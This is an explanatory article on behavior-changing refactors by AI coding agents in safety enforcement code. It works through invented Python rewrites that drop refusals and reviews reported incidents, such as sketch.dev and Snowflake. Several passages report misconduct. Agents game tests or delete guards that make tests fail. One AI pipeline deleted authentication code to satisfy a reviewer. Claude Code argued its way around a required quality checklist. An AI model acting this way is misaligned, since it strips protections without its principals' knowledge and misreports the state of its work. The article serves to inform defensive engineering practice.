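# Behavior-changing refactors by AI coding agents in safety enforcement code

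## Refactoring, safety enforcement code and what counts as the same behavior

Refactoring means restructuring existing code without changing what the program does. A programmer might split a long function into several short ones, rename a variable, or merge two copies of the same logic. Programmers have long done this by hand or with semi-automatic tools. Increasingly, they give the work to coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files, run tools on the result and propose the changes with little human help.

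In most code, a mistake during a refactor breaks something that a user or a test will soon run into. Safety enforcement code refuses, stops, limits or records actions for safety or security reasons. A mistake there can remove a refusal while every visible feature keeps working, and nobody notices until someone attempts the action that the code used to stop.

### Two definitions of refactoring

An early systematic treatment came from a doctoral thesis. Opdyke (1992), in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, catalogued restructuring operations and defined behavior preservation through inputs and outputs: run the program once before the refactoring and once after it, on the same inputs, and the output values must match. Each operation came with preconditions, facts about the program that have to hold for the operation to be safe. (For a few operations, no general procedure can decide whether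 a precondition holds.)

Opdyke uses a rename as an example of a failure. A class defines two functions, F2 and F3, and F3 calls F1, which the class inherits from its parent. Somebody renames F2 to F1. The program still compiles, but F3 now calls the renamed local function instead of the inherited one and probably behaves differently.

Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring* gave the word its usual definition, which he repeats in *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004). A refactoring reworks the inside of a program to make it easier to follow and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Programmers do this in small steps and test often to catch mistakes. Fowler objects to using the word for every kind of code cleanup. A September 2026 survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), draws a similar line for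 AI systems. It counts a change as refactoring only if the change has a structural aim and is also meant to preserve behavior. A change can have both aims and still fail to achieve them.

Even tools built for refactoring can introduce bugs. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) covers 226 bugs introduced by the automatic refactoring commands of three popular Java editors. In 185 cases the resulting program failed to compile, which a developer notices at once. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. For example, one command moved an array lookup outside the condition that protected it. The sample consists of reported bugs, so it can't show how often these commands fail, but it shows that successful compilation is weak evidence of unchanged behavior.

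### What "observable" takes in

Opdyke imagines a circle around the parts of the program that a refactoring touches. Anything inside the circle may change, as long as the results, including side effects, look the same from outside. Whether two versions count as having the same observable behavior therefore depends on where one draws the circle and what one can see from outside it.

For a function that checks whether a user may delete a record, the narrowest definition of behavior covers only the return value, yes or no. A wider definition includes exceptions, the error signals that interrupt a program's normal run. If the user database is down, the function might return "no", or it might raise an error and leave the decision to the code that called it. The function may also have side effects, such as adding one to a count of failed attempts. The order of operations matters too, since a permission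 check that runs after the deletion protects nothing. Timing can also matter, because a password check that runs longer the more characters are right gives an attacker information through its running time. If the function stops logging refusals, it can still return the same answers as before, but the people who watch that log for break-in attempts lose their evidence.

XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* points out that renaming a class changes the behavior of a program that loads the class by name, perhaps from a configuration file, and that reordering two statements can matter when another part of the program is changing the same variable at the same time. Even an extra space matters if a security system compares a checksum of the program's text. To rule out every such change, programmers would have to never rename anything and never touch concurrent code, limits that XP123 calls ridiculous.

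Whether refactored code has the "same behavior" depends on what someone chose to compare. Comparing return values and the main side effects is often enough for ordinary code, but safety enforcement code probably needs a longer list, because error paths and log entries are part of its job.

### Code whose job is to refuse

Enforcement code turns up in very different places. In a factory, an interlock cuts power to a press while the door of its safety cage is open. In a hospital's records system, a permission check decides whether the person logged in may see a given patient's file. And where an AI agent can run commands on a computer, a filter may stand between the agent and the machine, reading each command and refusing some. In outline, such a filter might look like this:

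```
def may_run(command, user):
    if command.program in BLOCKED:
        return False
    if command.writes_outside(PROJECT) and not user.approved:
        return False
    return True
```

The function refuses any program on a blocked list, and refuses to write files outside the project folder unless the user has approved it. A guard is a condition that must hold before an action goes ahead. The function's control flow is the order in which its statements run and the conditions that decide which of them run.

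Suppose the test for writing outside the project crashes because the command contains a file path it cannot parse. The function then returns neither True nor False, and the outcome depends on the code that called it. If that code treats a crash as a refusal, the filter is fail-closed, meaning that it refuses the action when the check hits an error or lacks information. If the calling code logs the error and runs the command anyway, the filter is fail-open. The three return statements don't determine which of these happens, so a refactor could turn a fail-closed filter into a fail-open one, or the reverse, without changing them.

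In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why it matters whether a mistake makes a protection mechanism refuse too much or allow too much. Levchenko (2017) presented the paper's principles to computer security students in *Principles*. If a mechanism lists what it permits and refuses everything else, a mistake tends to cause a wrong refusal, which people detect quickly. If it lists what it forbids and allows everything else, as the filter above does, a mistake tends to allow something it should refuse, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

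Normal use seldom includes attempts to do forbidden things. If a refactor makes a hospital's permission check too strict, a nurse who can't open a file will soon call the help desk. But if the check becomes too loose, nurses can still open every file they need, so they have no reason to call. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that ordinary use will not expose such errors and that protection code must be inspected line by line, which requires it to be small and simple. That requirement is a good reason to refactor enforcement code.

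Refusing is not always safe, however. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, argues that "deny access" may no longer suffice as a default for cars, planes and other physical systems. Stopping is safe for a press but dangerous for an aircraft control. A guard that has become too strict may therefore also be dangerous in such systems, although it is still more likely to get noticed.

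### Linters, complexity scores and tests

A linter checks code for breaches of style or quality rules without running it. Many linters can limit a number called cyclomatic complexity. McCabe (1976) introduced this number in *A Complexity Measure* because limiting length alone did not keep programs testable. For example, a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements can have about 33.5 million distinct paths through it.

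McCabe drew a program as a graph in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. For a single function with *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is *e* − *n* + 2. A lone if-then-else has four edges and four nodes, so its complexity is 2. McCabe proved that for programs built from ordinary ifs and loops, the complexity equals the number of decision points plus one, so one can compute it without the graph. McCabe preferred to count a compound condition such as "C1 and C2" as two decision points because it is equivalent to two nested ifs.

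`may_run` scores 4 by that rule, which is the starting 1 plus two ifs and one "and". Tools differ slightly in what they count. The rule in IBM's *What is cyclomatic complexity?* also counts each "and" and "or", as well as each branch that catches an error. The same function would score 3 under the rule in MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity*, which treats an if-statement as one decision point.

McCabe's projects used a ceiling of 10, "a reasonable, but not magical, upper limit", and programmers who went over it had to split the code up or redo it, unless the code was a long list of independent cases. The limit is still in use, and IBM describes it as the usual maximum per function in automated build pipelines. The stated purpose is still readability. Astral's *complex-structure (C901)*, which documents a current Python rule, says that functions with high scores are hard to understand and maintain.

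Safety enforcement code consists largely of conditions, and every guard raises the score, so a complexity rule is likely to flag a careful function with many guards. The score also depends only on the pattern of decisions, so swapping True and False throughout `may_run` would make it allow what it used to refuse but leave its score at 4.

Programmers usually guard against that kind of error with tests. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If a change breaks something that used to work, programmers call it a regression. Teams commonly require programmers to submit changes as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that others can review before it is merged into the main code. An automated merge gate can block the merge until the linter and the test suite both pass.

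### How a coding agent works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear the complexity warnings in a folder. The agent reads the files, edits a function, and runs the linter and the tests. If either fails, the agent reads the message, edits again and reruns both. When both pass, it stops editing and opens a pull request, usually with a written summary. Some teams add instruction files, known as skills, that tell the agent to make small edits, rerun the tests and inspect regressions. Liang and colleagues caution that including such an instruction is no evidence that the agent follows it.

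The weak point is the stopping condition. A correct refactor must behave the same as the old version on every input that could occur. A passing test suite shows only that the new version gives the expected answer on the suite's inputs, perhaps a few dozen, and only for the effects the tests check. The loop therefore ends with any rewrite that meets the complexity limit and passes the tests, even one that has lost a guard no test exercises. Liang and colleagues make the general point that passing tests does not by itself establish equivalent behavior. Gheyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers' test suites did not adequately exercise the refactored code. An agent that is allowed to edit the tests can also get a passing result by changing them.

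Agents now run this loop at large scale. On GitHub, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests. The figures don't measure quality or show how many of the drafts were refactors.

### Accidents, decisions and new code

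A refactor that changes behavior is easy to confuse with a deliberate policy change or a vulnerability in new code. If a company decides its agents may now use a program that `may_run` has always blocked, a developer can take the program off the blocklist. The filter becomes more permissive, but the company chose that, and the developer can state the decision in the pull request for a reviewer to judge. If an agent writes a new file-upload feature and leaves out the permission check, that is a vulnerability, possibly a serious one, but the agent hasn't removed a protection, because no earlier version refused anything.

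From here on, a behavior-changing refactor is a case where someone asks an agent to restructure `may_run`, the pull request describes a restructuring, and the filter then allows a command it used to refuse. Whether a change counts depends on its stated purpose, regardless of what went on inside the model. An agent may delete a guard because it kept a test from passing. Whether that is an "accident" is debatable, but it still counts because the person asked only for a tidier function.

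Unsafe changes are easier to check for in refactored code than in new code because the old version can serve as a reference, even where it had faults of its own. If the old filter wrongly allowed a command and the new one refuses it, the behavior has changed, and someone should get the chance to decide whether to keep the change.

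## How a style fix can change a safety check

A refactor leaves an old version to compare with, so a reader can often find cases that the new version no longer refuses just by working out what each version does. This comparison shows how a rewrite can change a safety check, but not how often agents produce such rewrites.

### One function, two versions

Suppose a machine's controller calls the following Python function before each movement. `speed` is the latest sensor reading, or `None` if no reading arrived. `override` is true while a maintenance supervisor's key is turned.

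```python
def permit(speed, door_open, override):
    if speed is None:
        return False
    if speed > 100:
        return False
    if door_open and not override:
        return False
    return True
```

The function refuses if the reading is missing, if the speed is above 100, or if the safety door is open without an override. Otherwise it permits the movement. An agent told to simplify the function might hand back this:

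```python
def permit(speed, door_open, override):
    return (speed or 0) <= 100 and (override or not door_open)
```

The door check still works, since "override on, or door closed" is the opposite of "door open and no override". The error is in `speed or 0`. In Python, `a or b` gives `a` if `a` counts as true and `b` otherwise. `None` counts as false, so a missing reading becomes a speed of 0, which is under the limit. A dead sensor therefore passes the speed check, whereas the old code kept the machine from moving when the sensor was dead.

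A linter that counts only branches scores the old version at 4 (three ifs, plus one) and the new version at 1. Radon, a program that measures the complexity of Python code, also counts each "and" and "or", as Code Climate explains, and by its count the score falls from 5 to 4. Either way the rewrite looks like an improvement. There is also a correct one-line version:

```python
return speed is not None and speed <= 100 and (override or not door_open)
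```

This line scores 1 by the first count and 4 by the second, the same as the faulty line, so an agent going by the score has no reason to prefer it.

One can compare the original with the faulty rewrite on 12 classes of input. The speed is missing, at most 100, or above 100; the door is open or closed; and the override is on or off.

| Speed | Door | Override | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
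| missing | closed | off | refuses | **permits** |
| missing | closed | on | refuses | **permits** |
| missing | open | off | refuses | refuses |
| missing | open | on | refuses | **permits** |
| at most 100 | closed | off | permits | permits |
| at most 100 | closed | on | permits | permits |
| at most 100 | open | off | refuses | refuses |
| at most 100 | open | on | permits | permits |
| above 100 | closed | off | refuses | refuses |
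| above 100 | closed | on | refuses | refuses |
| above 100 | open | off | refuses | refuses |
| above 100 | open | on | refuses | refuses |

The two versions behave differently for three classes of input. In all three, a reading is missing and the new code permits what the old code refused.

Suppose the test suite has one test for each of the eight classes with a numeric speed. All eight tests pass on both versions. A ninth test, for a missing reading, might not catch the change either. If its author picks the most alarming combination (no reading, door open, no override), the test passes because both versions refuse, the old one because of the missing reading and the new one because of the open door.

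Before the rewrite, a coverage report, which lists the lines the tests ran, would have shown that the eight numeric tests never reach the first `return False`. After the rewrite, the function body is a single line that every test runs, so the report shows full coverage.

The table omits readings of NaN ("not a number"), which some software uses to represent a failed measurement. In Python, both `NaN > 100` and `NaN <= 100` are false, so with a closed door, the old function permits the movement on a NaN reading and the new one refuses it. The rewrite happens to be safer here, but it changed the result even though replacing "refuse if above" with "permit if at most" looks like pure rearrangement.

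### Which rules could prompt the rewrite

A complexity cap of 10 would never flag a function that scores 4, but other common rules encourage the same kind of rewrite. In Astral's linter Ruff, *needless-bool (SIM103)* flags an `if` that returns True followed by a plain return of False, and recommends returning the condition itself. `permit` ends in the same shape with True and False swapped. For code that uses a value if there is one and a fallback if there isn't, Astral's *if-else-block-instead-of-if-exp (SIM108)* recommends the form `z = cond or other_cond`, the same idiom as `speed or 0`.

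A type checker, a tool that looks for operations on the wrong kind of value, can also lead an agent to change a safety check. If the code declares that `speed` may be `None`, a type checker will report an error for `speed <= 100`, since Python can't compare `None` with a number. Replacing `speed` with `speed or 0` fixes that error, but it also removes a crash that might have stopped the machine when `speed` was `None`.

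Ruff can apply some of its recommendations automatically. Astral's *Ruff v0.1.0* explains that a "safe" fix keeps the code's meaning and an "unsafe" one could change it. The automatic fix for SIM103 is labeled "unsafe" because the condition might not produce True or False. The new `permit` has the same flaw. If `override` holds the supervisor's badge number, the function can return that number where it used to return True. If an agent clears the warning by editing the file itself, the change has no such label.

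### Five more rewrites

**A deleted assert.** An `assert` statement raises an error if its condition is false. Bandit, a security linter for Python, flags each one it finds. OpenStack's *B101* documents the rule with this example:

```python
assert logged_in
display_assets()
```

Deleting the first line silences the warning but lets anyone see the assets. It also lowers the complexity score, because Radon adds a point for each assert.

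There is good reason for the warning, however, because starting Python with the `-O` option disables asserts. According to Python's reference manual, an assert is shorthand for an `if` that applies only while the built-in constant `__debug__` is true. The option makes that constant false, and Python then generates no code for asserts. Astral's *assert (S101)* describes the option as common in production and recommends an ordinary `if` that raises an error. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the same advice for security checks.

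The effect of deleting the assert therefore depends on whether the program runs with `-O`. With `-O`, the login check was already missing, so the deletion changes nothing, but the recommended fix makes the server refuse visitors it used to admit. Without `-O`, the deletion removes a working login check, and the recommended fix keeps it.

Astral recommends two replacements for `assert x > 0`, but they behave differently when `x` is NaN. The first raises an error `if not x > 0`, so it rejects NaN, as the assert did. The second, which Astral calls "even better", raises an error `if x <= 0`, so it lets NaN through.

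**A wider exception handler.** A rate limiter has to find out how many requests a client has already made:

```python
try: used = store.count(client)
except KeyError: used = 0         # new client, nothing recorded yet
except StoreDown: return False    # no count available, so refuse
```

An agent could merge the last two lines into `except Exception: used = 0`. Radon adds a point for each `except` branch, so this lowers the score by one. But every error now counts as zero requests, so when the database fails, the limit disappears for everybody. The limiter has changed from fail-closed to fail-open, and a test that never makes the database fail won't detect the change. This type of mistake is common enough that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, gave it its own category in the 2025 Top Ten, according to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025).

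AI systems may be especially prone to writing code that hides its failures. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes that training on human ratings rewards such code because raters mark down a crash more heavily than a quietly wrong result. Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for patterns such as swallowed errors and lost audit records. The scanner reported 0.435 high-severity findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. This difference fits the hypothesis, but the scan didn't test the proposed cause. Parris also built the scanner. The comparison covers AI-attributed code in general, so it provides little evidence about refactors in particular.

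**An early return that moves up.** The next function keeps a cache of its earlier answers to save work:

```python
if session.revoked: return False
if request in cache: return cache[request]
```

Suppose a function checks whether a session has been revoked and then looks up its cached permissions, and an agent swaps the two steps so that the faster lookup comes first. Every condition is still there, and the complexity score is the same. But after an administrator revokes a session, the function keeps returning that session's cached permissions. A test that tries a revoked session on an empty cache still passes. To expose the change, a test would have to make a request, revoke the session and then repeat the request.

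**A lookup table with a permissive default.** This function returns the largest sum that an employee may transfer:

```python
if role == "clerk": return 500
if role == "manager": return 5000
return 0
```

An ordinary complexity limit can prompt a refactor here, since each role adds a point and ten roles exceed a limit of 10. The linter flake8-simplify, whose rule list is reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, has a rule that recommends a dictionary in place of many equality checks. An agent might write `return {"clerk": 500, "manager": 5000}.get(role)`, which returns `None` for any role that isn't in the dictionary. If the calling code treats `None` as "no limit", a contractor who could transfer nothing can now transfer any amount.

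The fix is to write `.get(role, 0)`. Pylint's *consider-using-get / R1715* and Astral's *if-else-block-instead-of-dict-get (SIM401)* also replace an if-else with `.get`, but they start from code that already has a fallback and carry it over. When an agent turns a chain of ifs into a table by hand, it must itself carry over the fallback in the last line.

**A skipped audit record.** In this example, `record_attempt` writes a log entry and returns True if the write succeeded:

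```python
if record_attempt(user) and is_allowed(user): open_file()    # before
if is_allowed(user) and record_attempt(user): open_file()    # after
```

Python evaluates "and" from left to right and stops at the first false condition. The second version therefore never calls `record_attempt` when the user isn't allowed to open the file, so the log no longer contains refused attempts. Both versions open the file in the same cases, so a table like the one for `permit` would show no difference.

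### Why scores and tests miss lost refusals

Complexity scores stand in for how easy code is to understand, and passing tests stand in for correct behavior. Researchers use the same stand-ins. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI refactoring "correct" if the tests pass and "beneficial" if a score called CodeHealth rises. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg and Tornhill work. It runs from 1 to 10, and for Python it reflects the number and severity of 25 kinds of "code smell", such as deep nesting, duplicated code and functions with high cyclomatic complexity.

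These definitions suit that experiment quite well, because the programs solve programming-contest problems, which come with carefully made tests and require little beyond right answers. But enforcement code has to refuse in situations its developers may never have seen, and those situations are tested only if somebody thought of them.

If an agent removes guards one at a time to lower the score, it will put back the ones whose removal makes a test fail and leave out the rest. The rest are probably guards for rare conditions, such as a dead sensor or a failed database. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to cheat, although some agents do game their tests.

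An agent may also lack the one fact that would explain why odd-looking code is there. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits recounts how a developer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fix a crash in the firm's plagiarism detector. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it as a loop. The actual cause was two filenames that differed only in capitalization. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, but this function's inputs never allowed more than a few levels. The rewrite stopped the crash but left the program's output empty.

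The engineer noticed the empty output, and the unit tests also failed because the rewrite had broken the program's main job. But if `permit` loses a guard, it can still do its main job of letting a healthy machine move.

### Quality scores as commit gates

Some teams require the agent to reach a set score rather than letting it decide whether a better score is worth an edit. *GenAI-based development platform* (Richardson, 2026) describes a setup for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before each commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, the agent must complete a checklist that includes a linter that fixes some problems automatically, a type checker, a test-coverage check, and a CodeHealth score of 10, the maximum, for every file it modified.

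Claude Code didn't always comply, and according to Richardson, it often argued that a code smell was "pre-existing" or otherwise acceptable. So Richardson added a script that repeats most of the checklist, runs the tests and blocks the commit if anything fails. More checks run after the code reaches GitHub, where a score below 10 can block the merge.

Richardson reports that the required score has made the code significantly easier to maintain, and describes no lost safety check. But two features of the setup matter for enforcement code. First, the requirement covers the whole of every modified file. If an agent changes one error message in a file full of permission checks, and the file scores 9, the agent has to refactor the guards before it can commit, even though the request had nothing to do with refactoring. Second, the script overrides the agent's excuse even when the excuse is good.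 Some guards are complicated because the rules they enforce are complicated, and leaving them alone can be the right decision.

CodeScene sells tools that build the same loop into the agent's work. In its documented workflow, the agent gets a score and a list of problems, refactors, and measures again until it reaches a target. CodeScene's *Announcement* of a refactoring agent for pull requests describes two modes. One fixes only the problems that the pull request introduced, so it mostly leaves older guards unchanged. The other refactors existing code toward a chosen score, up to 10.0. In both modes, the changes go back to the pull request, where the team can inspect them.

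OpenAI has tried a setup with less human inspection. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's agent Codex. Background tasks regularly look for code that departs from the team's rules, update quality grades and open refactoring pull requests. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Lopopolo defends having few blocking checks by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. The argument works for mistakes that somebody notices early, but people may not notice early when a refactor makes a safety check stop refusing something it should refuse.

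However, one of the team's rules would have helped with `permit`. It requires Codex to check the form of data where it enters the program, so that later code doesn't rely on guesses. If the program rejects a missing speed there, `None` never reaches the function, and `speed or 0` does no harm.

More gates of this kind are likely. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) recommends stronger quality and security gates for agents' work. A security linter could catch some of the rewrites above, such as a handler that swallows every error. It would not flag `(speed or 0) <= 100`, because that is ordinary Python. To detect that error, a tool would need the old version of the line or a statement of what should happen when the sensor fails.

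### The case for simpler guards

One could reply that complicated guards are dangerous too. A reviewer can miss a hole in a 200-line permission function that would be obvious in a short one, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection code to be small for that reason. On this view the fault in `permit` lies with one bad rewrite, and a good rewrite would have made the function safer. Here is one:

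```python
def speed_ok(speed):
    return speed is not None and speed <= 100

def door_ok(door_open, override):
    return override or not door_open

def permit(speed, door_open, override):
    return speed_ok(speed) and door_ok(door_open, override)
```

This version gives the same answer as the original in all 12 classes of input, and it is easier to check. `speed_ok` has three classes of input and `door_ok` has four, so a reviewer can check seven cases and then confirm that `permit` requires a yes from both. With five independent conditions of four cases each, separate functions need 20 checks, while a single function that mixes the conditions could need 1,024.

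A lower score doesn't have to mean denser code, either. When someone proposed an automatic check for LLVM, a large compiler project, that would turn `if (e) return false; return x;` into `return !e && x`, a reviewer doubted that this usually simplifies anything and pointed out that code reviewers often recommend separate conditions and early returns instead, like those in the original `permit`. The one-line `permit` scores much better on a count of branches alone, but it might not score any better on CodeHealth, which penalizes conditions that combine several logical operations.

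Borg and colleagues offer some evidence that clean code is safer to edit. They had AI models refactor 5,000 Python programs and then ran the tests. All five mid-sized models broke programs with a CodeHealth score of at least 9 less often than programs with lower scores. Google's Gemma broke 44% of the higher-scoring programs and 59% of the rest, while Alibaba's Qwen, the most reliable of the five, broke 19% and 28%. Claude Code, which refactored 1,000 of the programs, broke about 5% in both groups. Its edits were also cautious. Most changed only names and formatting, and nearly two-thirds of its rewrites that passed the tests left the CodeHealth score unchanged.

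The models date from 2025, and contest programs are very different from interlocks, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to interlock code. The experiment also compares programs that were already clean with programs that weren't, and these may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem they solve. Even if cleanliness itself helps, it helps with later edits. Somebody first has to clean up the messy guards, and the mid-sized models broke messy code most often.

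## Reported incidents

The faulty rewrites of `permit` and the other functions are invented examples. Showing that the same thing has happened in a real system requires evidence that an AI wrote the change, that the change was meant as a refactor, and that a check then allowed something it used to refuse. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 described here has evidence of all three. In the best-documented case, an AI certainly wrote the refactor, but it broke ordinary error handling rather than a safety check.

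### The sketch.dev outages

On July 15, 2025, sketch.dev, a web-based coding agent service, had a series of outages. While refactoring the service's code, an AI had moved a block from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue`. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this turned error logging into an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

Both words control loops. `break` leaves the loop, while `continue` skips to its next round. Code with this fault might look as follows (this is an illustration, not the company's code):

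```python
while True:
    page = fetch_next_page()
    if page.failed:
        log("could not fetch page")
        break                # in the moved copy: continue
    process(page)
    if page.is_last:
        break
```

With `break`, the program logs a failed fetch once and moves on, but with `continue` it retries immediately and does nothing else until the error clears, writing a log entry for each failure.

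The company's engineers first blamed the wrong cause. Faults like this are easy to misdiagnose because the loop gets stuck only when the error occurs, so the new version can run normally for a while after release. When the loop does get stuck, the visible symptom is an overloaded server, which could have many causes.

A human had reviewed the refactor and missed the changed word. A pull request usually shows moved code as a deleted block in one file and an added block in another, so the reviewer has to compare the two word by word to spot a change. Most reviewers probably don't, because human programmers move code by cutting and pasting, which copies it exactly.

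The company explained that its agent moved code by deleting the old block and retyping it in the new place, so any word could come out wrong. In this case, a nearby comment contained the word "continue", which may have made the model more likely to write it. The company's fix was a clipboard tool that lets the agent copy and paste text unchanged.

That should prevent copying errors when an agent moves a block unchanged. It doesn't help when the agent means to rewrite the block, as with `permit`. Even a moved block often needs some edits, such as new variable names. Schneier classifies the outage as a failure of "processing integrity" and expects the general problem to be much harder to solve than this instance.

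One commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review instead of running automated tests on the old and new code. Another replied that programmers often skip tests for error handling because the tests can be more convoluted than the code they check. If so, error-handling code, where fail-closed checks operate, has the least test coverage.

Nothing in the sketch.dev code refused or limited an action for safety reasons, and the fault made itself known within a day by bringing the service down. The same slip in enforcement code could be much quieter. Suppose a permission check goes through a list of rules and obeys the first one that matches:

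```python
allowed = False
for rule in rules:
    if rule.matches(request):
        allowed = rule.allows
        break
return allowed
```

The first rule refuses a laptop that someone has reported stolen, and the second allows every computer on the office network. If the thief connects the laptop to the office network, both rules match, but the `break` ends the loop after the first, so the laptop is refused. If the `break` becomes a `continue`, the loop goes on to the second rule, which overwrites the refusal with an approval. The loop still ends when the list runs out, so nothing hangs or crashes, and requests that match only one rule get the same answer as before.

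### Reports of removed approval and authentication checks

OffSeq's *AI silently removed human-in-the-loop security checks during a large refactor* describes a kind of accident that sketch.dev did not have. A human-in-the-loop check makes a program wait for a person's approval before it acts, so removing one would let the program act without approval.

Almost none of this can be confirmed. The source is an entry in OffSeq's database of security threats, dated May 20, 2026, which is a machine-written summary of a post in a cybersecurity forum on Reddit. The entry names no product, model or company and includes no code, so it is evidence of little more than the fact that somebody reported such an event. It describes the report as anecdotal and the impact as speculative. The Reddit post had a score of 0 and little discussion. Its title ended with the question "Is this a known phenomenon?", so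 the person who posted it may have been looking for other cases.

Contrast Security, a security software company, describes how an AI pipeline removed authentication code, which checks who is making a request. Security, access-control and product reviewers had all raised problems with a draft, and the product reviewer objected to the authentication. The AI revising the draft received their comments as a flat list of severe issues, with no instructions for weighing them against each other. It resolved the sharpest objection by deleting the disputed code.

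The pipeline was not clearly doing a refactor, and the account doesn't show that the result ever went live. Here the AI deleted the check on purpose because that satisfied a reviewer, whereas the AI at sketch.dev changed a word by mistake. An agent that has to satisfy a linter could delete a check for a similar reason, and a clipboard tool would not prevent that.

### A safe pattern lost in a routine update

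A much better documented case involves a GitHub workflow at Snowflake, a cloud data company. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository. This one ran whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public bug report or request, and processed the issue's title using the company's login details for Jira, a task-tracking system.

The title is text that any stranger can write, so the old script treated it purely as data. On June 18, 2026, Snowflake merged a pull request called "Update jira workflows", which replaced that part of the script. Simplified, the change was this:

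```
before:  ISSUE_TITLE: <title>
         jq --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" ...

after:   TITLE=$(echo '<title>' | sed ...)
```

In the new version, GitHub pastes the title into the command before the shell runs it. A single quote in the title can therefore end the quoted text early, and the shell runs whatever comes next as a command. The new script's `sed` step was meant to neutralize quotes, but it ran after the title was already part of the command.

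The security firm Wiz (2026) found the flaw five days later with an AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities. The tool opened an issue with a specially written title and obtained a Jira access token, which gave it read access to Snowflake's engineering, compliance and bug-bounty projects. Snowflake restored the old pattern the same day. Both companies said the logs showed no access by anyone except Wiz.

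The workflow also had a condition meant to stop the script if a pull request's author was a certain bot. But an issue isn't a pull request, so the author field was always empty and never matched the bot's name, and the condition stopped no one. Even if it had worked, it would have excluded only that bot.

A change that looked like routine maintenance removed an existing protection, and an automated security scan of the final version failed to flag the removal. This is close to a behavior-changing refactor, although a title like "Update jira workflows" doesn't show whether the new behavior was supposed to match the old.

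Wiz first presented the flaw as AI-written because the merged change listed GitHub's Copilot as a co-author, but Copilot had contributed a separate fix to a different file in the same pull request. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* reports that The Hacker News checked the individual commits and traced the flawed lines to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post on August 17, 2026, and now says it is unclear whether AI helped with the change at all. The engineer could have used an AI tool that left no trace. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told ITPro that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough".

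Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused several outages at Amazon Web Services. In one of them, in December 2025, Kiro deleted and recreated part of its live environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. This was not a refactor. Amazon blamed human error. It has reportedly begun to require senior engineers to sign off on junior developers' AI-assisted changes, though Amazon disputes this.

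### A refactor of the Linux kernel

A language model is known to have written an entire Linux patch, including its description, that was merged for version 6.15. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin presented the patch as an example of what language models do well. Levin had reviewed and tested it.

The patch was an ordinary refactor that replaced a hand-built hash table, a structure for fast lookups, with the kernel's standard version. The model handled the tricky parts well. The old code gave the table's size as 128, but the standard version expects the base-2 exponent, so the model wrote 7 (2^7 = 128). It also removed an operation that was no longer necessary.

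The old table carried a marker, `__read_mostly`, that the new one lacked, and the patch's description didn't mention the removal. The marker is a request to store the table with other data that the kernel reads often and seldom changes. A reader noticed the removal on the day Corbet's article appeared and pointed out that the standard version has a variant that keeps the marker.

The marker affects only speed, and another reader thought that dropping it might be an improvement. No harm followed, and no check became weaker. The case matters because the change got past both Levin, who had written the kernel's standard hash table himself, and the maintainer who accepted the patch. The maintainer, posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, explained that he thought Levin had written the code and would not have "lightly removed" the marker without saying so. Because the patch description didn't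 mention a removal, he assumed nothing was missing. That is a sensible inference about a careful colleague, but it doesn't hold for a model that may not have taken the marker into account at all.

The two men disagreed about how much this mattered. Levin was unsurprised that people were arguing over a lost performance hint, and pointed out that kernel developers had submitted tool-generated patches for over a decade. The maintainer replied that those patches nearly always name the tool in their description. He had learned only from the article that a model wrote this one, and said he would have looked at it more critically if he had known.

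In many web frameworks, a programmer restricts a page to logged-in users by writing a line such as `@login_required` above the function that produces it. If an agent moves the function to another file without that line, the page no longer requires a login, but it still works normally for users who are logged in.

### Two accidents from before coding agents

Human programmers have made both kinds of mistake in security code, and two of the best-known cases did serious damage.

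In 2006 a developer at Debian, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, was trying to get rid of warnings from a memory checker. They showed that OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many programs, was reading memory that nothing had been written to. The developer traced the warnings to two lines in OpenSSL's random number generator that made the same function call. The developer asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether the lines could be removed, got an encouraging reply, and disabled both.

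One of the lines was unnecessary, but the other mixed the unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without that line, only the process ID still varied between runs. Linux assigns this number to each running program, and at the time it went up to 32,768. Debian could therefore produce only about 32,767 different keys for a given type of computer and kind of key, so an attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one.

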